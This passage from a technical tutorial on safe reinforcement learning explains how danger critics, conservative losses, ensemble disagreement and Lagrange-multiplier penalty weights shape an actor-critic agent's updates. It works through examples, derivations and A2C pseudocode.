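Suppose the policy took a safe corridor in 30 percent of episodes, and a false alarm reduces this to 0.1 percent. Evidence that the corridor is safe now arrives 300 times more slowly. Some still arrives because the entropy bonus keeps some probability on every action. The network may also learn from similar states that the corridor is safe, or it may extend the false alarm to those states. A balanced pool makes the problem worse, because safe states collected elsewhere raise the corridor's danger score if the corridor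 is on the danger list at all.

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much errors in the fear model can cost. When the agent uses its normal discount factor, the average loss in return, which counts the penalties of a perfect fear model, is at most of the order of

$$\lambda\,\frac{VC + \log(1/p)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled examples, $p$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $VC$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifier is. The loss increases with the penalty weight and decreases with the number of examples.

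The proof is only mildly reassuring. Its bound on the classifier's error has a constant of 3,200, so a network with a VC dimension of 10,000 would need more than 32 million examples before the bound fell below 100 percent. The proof also averages the error over the states the agent visits while using the imperfect fear model. A false alarm in a corridor the agent avoids hardly affects this average, even if the best route runs through that corridor.

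### Deliberate overestimation

Because a missed danger can end in a catastrophe and a false alarm costs only reward, the designer may prefer a critic that errs upwards. The critic in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* does this with an extra term in its loss:

$$L = \alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

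Here $\mathcal D$ is the stored experience and $y$ is the usual bootstrapped target. The last term is the ordinary squared error. The term multiplied by $\alpha$ raises the scores of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions in the stored data. These two effects cancel where the policy matches the data exactly, but the score goes up where the policy has moved towards an action with few examples.

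If the critic could store a separate score for every action, the loss would be smallest at

$$Q_c(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the action's share of the stored data in that state. Suppose two actions each make up half of the data, the policy now picks them 80 and 20 percent of the time, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The score of the favoured action rises by 0.3 and the score of the other falls by 0.3. On average over the policy's choices, the critic overestimates danger by 0.18, but it does not overestimate it for every action. An action that the policy has been abandoning gets a score below its target, and this includes dangerous actions that the policy has rightly learned to avoid.

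The researchers used $\alpha = 0.5$ and reported nearly the same performance with values of 0.05 and 5. The amount of overestimation may therefore have mattered less to their results than the theory suggests.

The method comes with a guarantee about every update of the policy. With high probability, the new policy's chance of failure in an episode is at most

$$d + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

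where $d$ is the danger budget and $\zeta$ is the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of episodes. $\Delta$ is the average overestimate of the danger advantage, $\delta$ limits how far one update can move the policy, and $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average danger advantage of the new policy in any state. The last term covers the possibility that the new policy visits different states from the old one. If the critic overestimates danger by enough, $\Delta$ cancels both error terms and the failure rate stays within the budget.

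This condition is hard to meet with the experiments' settings. The researchers use a worst-case value of 2 for $\epsilon_c$ when they calculate how large $\alpha$ has to be. With that value, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\Delta$ would have to be larger than 28, but danger scores between 0 and 1 can't produce an overestimate of more than 2. The guarantee could still hold if $\epsilon_c$ were much smaller than its worst case, but nobody can calculate $\epsilon_c$ before the update.

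The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes has a danger score of at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the unused part of the budget. With a budget of 0.03 and no recent failures, the limit is 0.0003. Once more than 3 percent of recent episodes have failed, the limit is negative, and no danger score can meet it because the score is a probability. In practice, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest score, even if that score is over the limit. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

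They tested the method in five simulated tasks: two in which a vehicle avoids traps, two in which a robot arm pushes a block, and one in which a four-legged robot walks. The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods for safe exploration. Its returns were similar to or better than those of every other method, including one with no safety constraint. The closest competitor, which estimated danger with an ensemble of 20 networks instead of the conservative loss, also got close to zero failures but took longer. Each result is an average over only four training runs.

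Even with a budget of zero, the agent failed quite often at first. Failure rates fell below the limit after about 500 episodes across the different budgets, and the return improved more slowly under stricter budgets. The method both penalises the actor and screens its actions, so these results do not separate the two effects.

### Updating the critic as the policy changes

A designer who has trained a danger critic in advance can freeze it or keep training it on the new task. Freezing it prevents forgetting but also makes its false alarms permanent.

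*Learning to be Safe* compares its method on the walking robot with and without online training of the danger critic. With online training, the robot fell less often on average during pre-training, and its failure rate was more stable. In the later, faster task it earned significantly more reward. The researchers attribute this to correcting a critic that had become too pessimistic.

The paper shows this comparison only as curves, gives no numbers for the size of the effect, and does not define "online". The natural reading is that the alternative was a frozen critic. That fits the later task but not pre-training, where a frozen critic would never have learned anything. The paper also uses "online" for its small store of recent episodes, so the alternative may have been a critic trained on the whole history. Either way, the result suggests that experience from the current, more careful policy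 helps remove false alarms.

### Disagreement between critics

The conservative loss depends on how the current policy differs from the stored data. Training several critics and comparing their predictions is a more direct way to find where a critic lacks data. The critics should agree where they have many examples and differ where they must extrapolate.

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) uses this idea with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that restricts how much each update can change the policy. It trains five danger critics, starting from different random weights, to predict the same bootstrapped cost target. At each update, each critic trains on a random four-fifths of the samples. The standard deviation $u(s,a)$ of the five predictions measures how much they differ for action $a$ in state $s$.

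The actor's update already includes a penalty for the danger advantage. Hou and colleagues increase this penalty for actions on which the critics disagree. They derive the increase from Louis Bachelier's 1900 option-pricing formula, but in their version almost everything in the formula cancels, leaving a constant times the disagreement $u$. The constant is about 0.002 at their default settings, so the extra term has little effect unless the disagreement is much larger than the differences in danger advantage.

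To check that disagreement reflects missing data, Hou and colleagues took 15 trained policies and retrained the critics after deleting one region of the training data. They then measured how well disagreement identified the deleted region, using a score (AUC) that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification. In two comparisons, the score was 0.168 and 0.099 higher than for critics that had lost the same amount of data without the targeted deletion. This suggests that disagreement responds to gaps in the data, but the improvement is moderate.

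The disagreement term had mixed effects on the finished policies. Hou and colleagues removed it in three tasks and compared the results with the full method, using five training runs for each. The term increased return in one navigation task, reduced the cost of the worst episodes in another, and improved both in a task with a one-legged hopping robot, where results varied a lot between runs. Reversing the term's sign, which rewarded the actor for actions on which the critics disagreed, raised the cost of the worst episodes in both navigation tasks. Using ten critics instead of five brought no clear benefit.

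The effect of the disagreement term also depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$, which multiplies the whole danger part of the update. In this method $\lambda$ falls to zero when the average cost is well below the budget, so the disagreement term then has no effect. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, $\lambda$ was above zero in only 0.1 percent of the recorded updates, so the disagreement term can explain very little of the agent's behaviour there.

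Five critics can also give similar estimates that are all wrong, since they learn from the same target and largely the same data. Disagreement between them is useful at a cold start because it can mark an unfamiliar region before anything has gone wrong there, but it also marks harmless unfamiliar regions. The penalty then steers the actor away from those regions and from the data that would bring the critics into agreement, so these false alarms can persist too.

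## How the penalty changes the actor's update

A danger critic affects behaviour only through the actor's gradient. A designer can subtract the danger from the reward before any critic learns, from the advantage after two critics have produced estimates, or directly from the objective that the actor maximises. All three methods can produce the same average update if the critics are exact and the penalty weight is fixed, but the updates usually differ when the critics are learned and the weight changes during training.

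### Subtracting danger from the reward

The simplest method leaves the actor-critic algorithm alone and changes the reward. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, define a penalised reward

$$\hat r_t = r_t - \lambda c_t$$

and train an ordinary actor and critic on it. The critic learns one value that mixes reward and danger, so no network predicts danger by itself.

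The critic can pass the penalty back to earlier actions by bootstrapping. Tessler and colleagues tested this with A2C in a grid world where a rover must reach a goal and the shorter path has more rocks to crash into. They compared their method with one that solved the same constrained problem using the totals observed in whole runs instead of a critic's estimates. With failure limits of 1 percent and 50 percent, the version with the critic converged faster and had lower variance. This is evidence for bootstrapping the penalty, but the experiment didn't test whether a mixed critic is better than two separate ones.

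Bootstrapping is less effective when the penalty comes long after the action that caused it. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) considers tasks with a constraint that applies only at the last step of an episode. The last reward becomes

$$\hat r = r - \lambda\,\xi - \psi\,\mathbb{1}[\xi>0]$$

where $\xi$ is the size of the violation and $\psi$ is a fixed charge for any violation at all. With $\lambda=1$ and $\psi=0.5$, a violation of 0.01 costs 0.51, so the agent gains little by reducing a violation without eliminating it. The paper notes that critic-based methods have difficulty carrying this penalty back through a long episode.

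Some methods also include the danger budget in the reward. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) subtracts $\lambda(c-d)$ from the reward $r$ for each constraint, where $d$ is the limit on the average cost per step. A step with no cost then earns a bonus of $\lambda d$. The bonus is harmless in that paper because the value function measures rewards relative to their long-run average, and a constant shifts both equally. In a task where episodes can end early, the same bonus would reward the agent for prolonging the episode.

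### Subtracting danger from the advantage

The penalised advantage from the first section, $A_r-\lambda A_c$, combines the reward advantage $A_r$ and the danger advantage $A_c$, which come from separate critics. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, train separate critics with PPO. They also divide the combined gradient by $1+\lambda$, because a large $\lambda$ can otherwise make an actor update so large that learning becomes unstable.

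The division changes only the size of the step and keeps the balance between reward and danger the same. At $\lambda=3$, the reward gradient has a weight of 25% and the danger gradient 75%. At $\lambda=99$, the weights are 1% and 99%, so the actor learns almost nothing about the task until $\lambda$ falls again.

### Putting danger in the actor's loss

Soft actor-critic (SAC) has no advantage to subtract from. Its reward critic scores state-action pairs, and its actor learns by changing its actions to raise that score. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, start from this method and add a second critic for voltage and line-load violations in a power grid. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version for several agents that share a reward critic and a cost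 critic. For a single agent, the actor's loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\Big[\beta\log\pi(a|s)-Q_r(s,a)+\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the stored experience and $\beta$ is the weight of the entropy bonus.

When actions are continuous, SAC writes each action as a function of the actor's parameters and some random noise. The gradient then passes through the critic, and its danger part is

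$$\lambda\,\frac{\partial Q_c}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}$$

The actor therefore learns from the slope of the danger score, whereas the A2C update uses its value. If the danger critic gives 0.99 to every steering angle near the chosen one, the slope is close to zero and the penalty has almost no effect, even though the danger is extreme. A fixed penalty like $\psi$ has the same problem, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

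A designer can also penalise only danger above a threshold $\tau$, by replacing $Q_c(s,a)$ with

$$\max\big(0,\;Q_c(s,a)-\tau\big)$$

Penalizing only danger scores above a threshold ignores small scores, many of which may be false alarms, and avoids giving up reward to reduce a risk that is already acceptable. But if the threshold is 0.05, the penalty does nothing to move the actor from a risk of 0.04 to one of 0.001.

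The threshold can apply before or after averaging. Suppose an action leads to a total cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the threshold is 6. The average cost is 5, so a threshold applied after averaging gives no penalty. Applying the threshold to each outcome first gives an average excess of 2, because half of the outcomes exceed 6 by 4. Moghimi and Ávila Pires penalise this average excess, so their actor's objective applies the threshold to each predicted outcome before averaging.

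Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, add a different danger term to the action value. For an agent with a few discrete actions, it would be roughly

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=-\frac{\pi(a|s)\,Q_c(s,a)}{V_c(s)}$$

This is the negative of the action's share of the total expected danger. The paper's version handles continuous actions and sums the danger of all actions close to $a$. The result enters the actor's gradient as a constant, so it works like a penalty on the advantage rather than through the critic's gradient.

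They prove that the term doesn't change which policy is best among those that never incur any cost, since it is zero for all of them. The proof doesn't cover policies that still carry some risk. Because the term includes the action's probability, a dangerous action that the policy seldom takes gets only a small penalty. At the fork from the first section, with a 20 percent risk of a fall on the short route and 2 percent on the long one, the two penalties are equal when the agent takes the short route one time in eleven. When it takes the short route less often than that, the penalty is larger for the safer route, so even a very large weight doesn't eliminate the short one. Kwon and colleagues also use a separate shield that filters out unsafe actions, which may make this less of a problem in practice.

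### Why the current state's danger is not enough

Subtracting a state critic's score for the current state, $\lambda d(s_t)$, from the advantage at step $t$ does not change the actor's average update, however accurate the score is.

Let $b(s)$ be any term that depends only on the current state. Its expected contribution to the actor's gradient in that state is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a|s)\big]=b(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi(a|s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

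The first step uses the fact that the gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. The probabilities then cancel, leaving the gradient of their sum, which is zero because the sum is always 1. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.

A larger $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the penalty is the same for every action in a given state. If $d(s)=0.8$ and $\lambda=10$, the penalty subtracts 8 from the advantage of whichever action the agent samples. This makes that action less probable, whether it is safe or dangerous. These changes cancel on average but add a lot of noise. If the algorithm then rescales the advantages to a standard size, this noise also shrinks the useful part of the signal.

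Scoring the *next* state avoids this, because that state depends on the action. Subtracting $d(s_t)$ from the reward also affects the update, because the reward at step $t$ contributes to the returns of earlier actions. The critic's prediction for $s_t$ includes the penalty, so the penalty cancels out when the critic rates $a_t$, but it still lowers the return of the action that led the agent into $s_t$.

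### When the methods give the same gradient

For a fixed policy and a fixed $\lambda$, the value of the penalised reward splits into two parts:

$$\hat V(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\gamma^k(r_{t+k}-\lambda c_{t+k})\Big]=V_r(s)-\lambda V_c(s)$$

A2C estimates the advantage from $n$ observed steps and the critic's value for the state after them. With the penalised reward, this estimate is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k(r_{t+k}-\lambda c_{t+k})+\gamma^n\hat V(s_{t+n})-\hat V(s_t)$$

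Substituting $V_r-\lambda V_c$ for $\hat V$ and collecting terms gives $\hat A_t=\hat A_{r,t}-\lambda\hat A_{c,t}$. Penalising the reward therefore gives the same advantage estimate as penalising the advantage directly, for every sample and not just on average.

The actor's loss gives the same result if the actions are discrete and the penalty is $\lambda Q_c$ with no threshold. Leaving out the entropy bonus, the gradient that raises the objective in one state is

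$$\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a|s)\big[Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

By the proof above, subtracting $V_r(s)-\lambda V_c(s)$ from the bracket turns it into $A_r-\lambda A_c$ without changing the actor's expected update. SAC still differs from A2C in practice because it averages over states from its stored experience, many of which the current policy may rarely visit.

The equality holds only if reward and cost have the same discount factor and the danger measure is an expected sum of costs. The average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes, for example, isn't a sum of separate costs for each step, so the designer can't simply subtract it from the reward.

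The critics must also be exact or make matching errors. The errors match if each critic is a weighted sum of the same fixed features of the state. The learning step is then linear too, so a mixed critic that starts equal to $V_r-\lambda V_c$ stays equal to it as all three critics learn from the same data. This isn't true of neural networks, where the effect of one example depends on what the network has already learned. A mixed network may use most of its capacity on frequent rewards and fit the rare costs badly. A separate danger critic avoids this problem.

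### When the penalty weight changes

Most constrained methods adjust $\lambda$ during training, and a mixed critic then has to relearn its values. Until it does, its predictions still use the old weight. If the weight has just changed from $\lambda_{\text{old}}$ to $\lambda_{\text{new}}$, the danger part of the advantage estimate is

$$-\lambda_{\text{new}}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k c_{t+k}-\lambda_{\text{old}}\big[\gamma^n V_c(s_{t+n})-V_c(s_t)\big]$$

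Costs that the agent has just observed count at the new weight, while costs that the critic predicts still count at the old one.

For example, suppose $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 4, with updates after every step and no discounting. A car turns towards a cliff, and its chance of going over rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The correct penalty for the turn is $4\times(0.6-0.1)=2.0$, but the stale critic gives $0.6-0.1=0.5$. If the car then goes over, the correct penalty for the last action is $4\times(1-0.6)=1.6$, but the stale critic gives $4-0.6=3.4$. The new weight therefore takes full effect only at the crash, when the car can no longer turn back.

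The $V_c(s_t)$ part of this error doesn't bias the update, because it depends only on the current state, but the $V_c(s_{t+n})$ part does until the critic's estimates become accurate.

Stooke and colleagues chose separate critics because $\lambda$ may change rapidly. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does the same for several constraints, with one critic for the reward and one for each cost. According to the paper, each critic then has to adapt only to the agent's changing behaviour, and not also to changes in the scale of its target.

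Tessler and colleagues deal with the problem by using three learning rates. The critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly, and $\lambda$ changes slowest, so the critic should have time to adapt. Their proof that the method converges relies on this separation. But Stooke and colleagues point out that when $\lambda$ changes slowly, the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty is large enough to stop it.

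### Normalising the two advantages

Many implementations subtract the batch average from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation, which keeps the updates at a similar size throughout training. With a danger critic, the update depends on whether they do this before or after combining the reward and danger advantages.

Hou and colleagues normalise first, so that large rewards don't drown out the danger signal. Leaving out their disagreement term, the combined advantage is

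$$\frac{A_r-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\lambda\,\frac{A_c-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}=\frac{1}{\sigma_r}\left[A_r-\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_c}\,A_c\right]+\text{constant}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the batch averages and standard deviations. The constant has no effect on the average update, so the effective penalty weight is $\lambda\sigma_r/\sigma_c$.

The penalty's effective weight can be very different from $\lambda$. If reward advantages have a standard deviation of 2 and danger advantages have a standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of 0.05, $\lambda = 1$ acts like a weight of 40. If the agent becomes safer and $\sigma_c$ falls to 0.005, the effective weight rises to 400. In a batch with no real danger, $\sigma_c$ may reflect only small errors in the danger critic, and normalising makes those errors as large as a signal from real danger. A minimum value for the standard deviation limits this effect, and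 *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization* uses one to keep its advantages from exploding.

Combining the advantages first and then normalising the result preserves the ratio between reward and danger, since both get divided by the same number. However, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue that separate normalisation is better. They studied an algorithm without a critic, which compares several attempts from the same starting point. If the designer combines first, changing the weight of one constraint also changes the shared standard deviation, and with it the strength of the reward and every other constraint. Relative to normalised signals, constraint $k$ then has the weight

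$$\tilde\lambda_k=\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the combined signal. A cost that varies little has little influence, even if $\lambda_k$ is large.

They tested both orders in a grid world where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running its battery low. The limit for each violation was 1 percent. Combining first drove both violation rates almost to zero early in training and kept them there, although the learned weights were small. Normalising first let the rates rise towards the limit and gave more consistent results across five training runs.

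In a driving test, combining first had the opposite fault. The weight on staying within the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the car still left that area too often. In the first stage of the test, the car stayed within it in 88.7 percent of scenes when the researchers combined first and in 92.8 percent when they normalised first, against a target of 99 percent. But normalising first reduced the score for progress along the route from 0.868 to 0.796.

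Combining first was therefore too strict in one task and too lenient in the other, which fits the explanation that the balance depended on how much each signal varied. But the results don't show that separate normalisation is always right, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained objective. The units of $\lambda$ hardly matter if an algorithm adjusts it until the agent meets a budget. They do matter when a designer sets $\lambda=3$ because they consider one fall as bad as losing three units of reward, and only combining first preserves that decision.

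Stooke and colleagues rescale the gradients instead of the advantages. They multiply the danger gradient by

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta J_r\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_\theta J_c\rVert}$$

so that reward and danger contribute equally at $\lambda=1$. They tested this by multiplying all rewards in a navigation task by 0.1, 1 or 10. Without the rescaling, the three agents learned very differently, but with it their learning curves were nearly identical. This makes the same settings usable in more tasks, but here too $\lambda$ stops being a price in units of reward.

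### Counting the same danger at every step

The per-step cost $c_t$ records harm at one step, while the long-run danger score $Q_c(s_t,a_t)$ adds up the harm expected over all later steps. If a designer subtracts this score from every reward, the return counts the same expected harm more than once, because the return also sums over steps.

Suppose an agent needs five steps to cross a bridge, and there is a 20 percent chance that the bridge collapses at the last step. An accurate danger critic gives 0.2 at each step. Without discounting, the penalties add up to

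$$5\times 0.2\,\lambda=1.0\,\lambda$$

although the expected cost of the collapse is only $0.2\lambda$. The agent is charged as if the bridge were certain to fall.

Multiplying $\lambda$ by 0.2 would correct the penalty for this bridge but not for a longer or shorter one. A route with two steps at a risk of 0.3 would receive a total penalty of $0.6\lambda$, while one with ten steps at a risk of 0.1 would receive $1.0\lambda$. The first route is three times as dangerous but would receive the smaller penalty because it has fewer steps.

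The fear model of Lipton and colleagues repeats its penalty in this way because each penalised target includes the value of the next state, which already contains the later penalties. With a fear radius of 20 and scores close to 1 throughout, the total could approach $20\lambda$. This repetition may be useful because it gives the agent a strong reason to leave the danger zone early. But it also means that $\lambda$ is not the total penalty for one catastrophe, and that changing the fear radius changes that total.

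Subtracting the danger advantage avoids penalizing the same risk repeatedly. Stepping onto the bridge has a higher danger score than the alternatives, so it gets a penalty. Once the agent is on the bridge, if no action can change the risk, every action scores 0.2 and the danger advantage is zero. Penalizing only the increase in the danger score at each step also stops the total penalty from growing with the length of the route, but this kind of shaping can leave the optimal policy unchanged.

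A prediction can also be counted twice within a single step if two danger terms contain it. Hou and colleagues designed their disagreement term so that the critics' average prediction cancels out, because the danger advantage already includes the expected cost.

### The gradient at the fork

The fork shows how the penalty changes an actual decision. The short route has a return of 1.0 and a danger of 0.20, against 0.7 and 0.02 for the long one. Let the actor have one adjustable number, or logit, for each route, with

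$$\pi(\text{short})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{short}}}}{e^{z_{\text{short}}}+e^{z_{\text{long}}}}$$

This is a softmax policy. At even odds, the average return is 0.85 and the average danger is 0.11, so the advantages are:

| Route | $A_r$ | $A_c$ | $A_r-\lambda A_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.15 | 0.09 | $0.15-0.09\lambda$ |
| Long | −0.15 | −0.09 | $-0.15+0.09\lambda$ |

The derivative of $\log\pi(\text{short})$ with respect to $z_{\text{short}}$ is $1-\pi(\text{short})=0.5$, and that of $\log\pi(\text{long})$ is $-\pi(\text{short})=-0.5$. Averaging over the two routes, the expected gradient on the short route's logit is

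$$0.5\times0.5\,(0.15-0.09\lambda)+0.5\times(-0.5)\,(-0.15+0.09\lambda)=0.25\,(0.30-0.18\lambda)$$

The 0.30 is the short route's extra reward, and the 0.18 is its extra danger.

| $\lambda$ | Gradient on the short route's logit | Route that becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.075 | Short |
| 1 | 0.030 | Short |
| 1.5 | 0.0075 | Short |
| 5/3 | 0 | Neither |
| 3 | −0.060 | Long |

At $\lambda=1.5$ the gradient is only a tenth of its original size, but it still favours the short route. Without an entropy bonus, the agent would eventually take that route almost every time and fall on 20 percent of its trips, just as it would with no penalty. A penalty below the turning point of 5/3 only makes the agent slower to learn to take the short route.

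The entropy bonus makes this switch slightly less sharp. With $\beta=0.01$, the difference between the policy's logits settles at $(0.30-0.18\lambda)/0.01$. At $\lambda=1.5$ this difference is 3, so the agent takes the short route about 95 percent of the time.

How quickly the policy changes depends on its current probability $p$ of taking the short route. The gradient is $p(1-p)(0.30-0.18\lambda)$. If the agent already takes the short route 99 percent of the time, a penalty weight of $\lambda = 3$ gives a gradient of about −0.0024, which is about 25 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$. A penalty introduced late in training may therefore take a long time to have a visible effect.

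A threshold changes the value of $\lambda$ at which the sign flips. If the designer penalises only danger above 0.05, the short route has an excess of 0.15 and the long route has none, so the sign flips at $\lambda=0.30/0.15=2$. If the threshold is 0.20 or higher, neither route gets a penalty, so no value of $\lambda$ changes the outcome.

These are averages, and individual trips can differ considerably. If A2C estimates the danger advantage from the observed cost, a fall on the short route gives $1-0.11=0.89$, while a trip without a fall gives $-0.11$. On four out of five short-route trips, the danger term therefore pushes the policy toward that route. The danger advantage still averages 0.09, but a critic that scores actions can supply 0.09 on every trip.

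### A2C with a danger critic

The pseudocode below is for discrete actions. It uses the penalised advantage and a critic that scores actions, and it keeps the penalty weight constant. It assumes that a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and ends the episode.

```
initialise actor π, reward critic V, danger critic Qc, empty store M

repeat:
    run π for up to 5 steps in each parallel environment
    add each (s, a, c, s_next, ended) to M

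    # actor and reward critic: fresh data only
    for each segment:
        R = 0 if the episode ended, otherwise V(s_last)
        for each step i, from last to first:
            R  = r[i] + γ * R
            Ar = R - V(s[i])
            Ac = Qc(s[i], a[i]) - sum over b of π(b|s[i]) * Qc(s[i], b)
            A  = Ar - λ * Ac          # treat A as a constant

            actor gradient  += A * ∇log π(a[i]|s[i]) + β * ∇H(π(s[i]))
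            critic gradient += ∇(R - V(s[i]))²       # treat R as a constant
    move π up its average gradient
    move V down its average gradient

    # danger critic: stored data
    draw a batch from M
    for each stored step:
        y = c                         if the episode ended
        y = c + γc * sum over b of π(b|s_next) * Qc(s_next, b)   otherwise
    move Qc down the average gradient of (Qc(s, a) - y)²
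             # treat y as a constant
```

If $A$ were not a constant, training could increase the actor's objective by lowering the danger scores instead of changing the actions. The danger critic should also have its own layers, or its errors will alter the features that the actor uses.

To subtract danger from the reward instead, the designer would remove the danger critic, replace `r[i]` with `r[i] - λ * c[i]`, and use `Ar` as the whole advantage. To put danger in the actor's loss, the designer would keep the danger critic but replace the sampled penalty `-λ * Ac * ∇log π(a[i]|s[i])` with `-λ * sum over b of ∇π(b|s[i]) * Qc(s[i], b)`. The sum covers every action in the state, including ones the agent didn't take, so it can make a dangerous action less likely before the agent tries it. The sum also relies more on the critic's scores for actions that rarely appear in the data.

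## Choosing the weight of the penalty

The A2C agent with a danger critic still needs a value for $\lambda$. The simplest choice is a constant, but most constrained methods adjust $\lambda$ during training until the measured danger matches a budget.

### Fixed weights

A fixed $\lambda$ sets how much reward offsets one unit of harm. It suits a designer who already knows that amount, such as a delivery company that earns a fee for each parcel and pays a known sum for each breakage. More often, the designer knows how much harm is acceptable and has to find the right $\lambda$ by training an agent, measuring its danger and trying again.

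Tessler and colleagues showed that the right weight for one task is a poor guide to the right weight for another. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25 percent. The table gives the final reward, with the torque in brackets. The last column shows their method, which learns $\lambda$ during training.

| Robot | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=100$ | Learned $\lambda$ |
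|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94 (30.4%) | 17 (32.8%) | 12 (2.4%) | 73 (24.0%) |
| Walker | 3,364 (24.6%) | 824 (13.6%) | 266 (17.8%) | 592 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2,611 (31.5%) | 866 (15.7%) | 329 (14.3%) | 1,139 (26.0%) |
| Humanoid | 617 (28.6%) | 1,152 (28.5%) | 119 (30.5%) | 606 (24.3%) |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,990 (37.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | −2.4 (13.9%) | 1,547 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1,313 (36.7%) | 1,012 (16.6%) | 957 (16.7%) | 1,032 (15.2%) |

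At $\lambda=0.1$, the Half-Cheetah earned nothing, while the Ant kept 77 percent of its reward. The Swimmer lost most of its reward and still used more torque than it did without a penalty. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a large fixed penalty can outweigh the reward early in training, when the agent earns little. The agent then settles quickly on a policy that satisfies the constraint and ignores the task, which would explain the Half-Cheetah's result.

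### Phasing the weight in

Raising $\lambda$ gradually from zero, as Lipton and colleagues did, gives the agent time to learn the task and the danger critic time to become accurate.

The designer still has to know the final weight, and must also guess how long the danger critic needs to train. Phasing in the weight is suitable only if harm early in training is acceptable and the agent can still change its behaviour later. At the fork, the short route has a return of 1.0 and a 20 percent risk of a fall, while the long route has a return of 0.7 and a 2 percent risk, so the long route scores higher after the penalty only once $\lambda$ passes 5/3. If $\lambda$ rises steadily from 0 to 3, the agent learns to take the short route for the first 56 percent of the schedule. By then it may take that route almost every time and be slow to switch.

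### Learning the weight from a budget

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that the algorithm learns from the budget. The method starts by writing the constrained problem as a single expression:

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=J_r(\pi_\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi_\theta)-d\big)$$

The actor changes $\theta$ to raise $L$, while $\lambda$ changes to lower it and must stay at zero or above. If the policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit. If the policy is within the budget, $L$ is lowest at $\lambda=0$, where it equals the return. The policy with the highest $L$ under the least favourable $\lambda$ is therefore the one with the highest return within the budget.

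The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c-d)$. Taking a step of size $\eta$ in the opposite direction gives the multiplier rule:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

The weight rises when danger exceeds the budget and falls when danger is below it. The rule keeps the weight from going below zero because a negative weight would reward the agent for causing harm. With $\eta=0.1$, an agent that always takes the short route exceeds a budget of 0.05 by 0.15, so each update adds 0.015 to $\lambda$. Starting from zero, $\lambda$ takes 112 updates to pass 5/3, and until then the agent falls on one trip in five.

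*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) notes that the budget $d$ affects only the multiplier's update. The budget contributes $\lambda d$ to $L$, and this term is the same for every policy, so it drops out of the actor's gradient.

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), by Tessler and colleagues, combines this rule with the penalised reward from the previous section. It measures $J_c$ from the costs in observed episodes instead of using the critic's estimate. In a system with a separate danger critic, this would also compensate for errors in the scale of the critic's scores. If the scores were all twice as high as they should be, $\lambda$ would settle at half the value and the penalty would be the same. Adjusting $\lambda$ wouldn't correct a critic that ranks actions in the wrong order.

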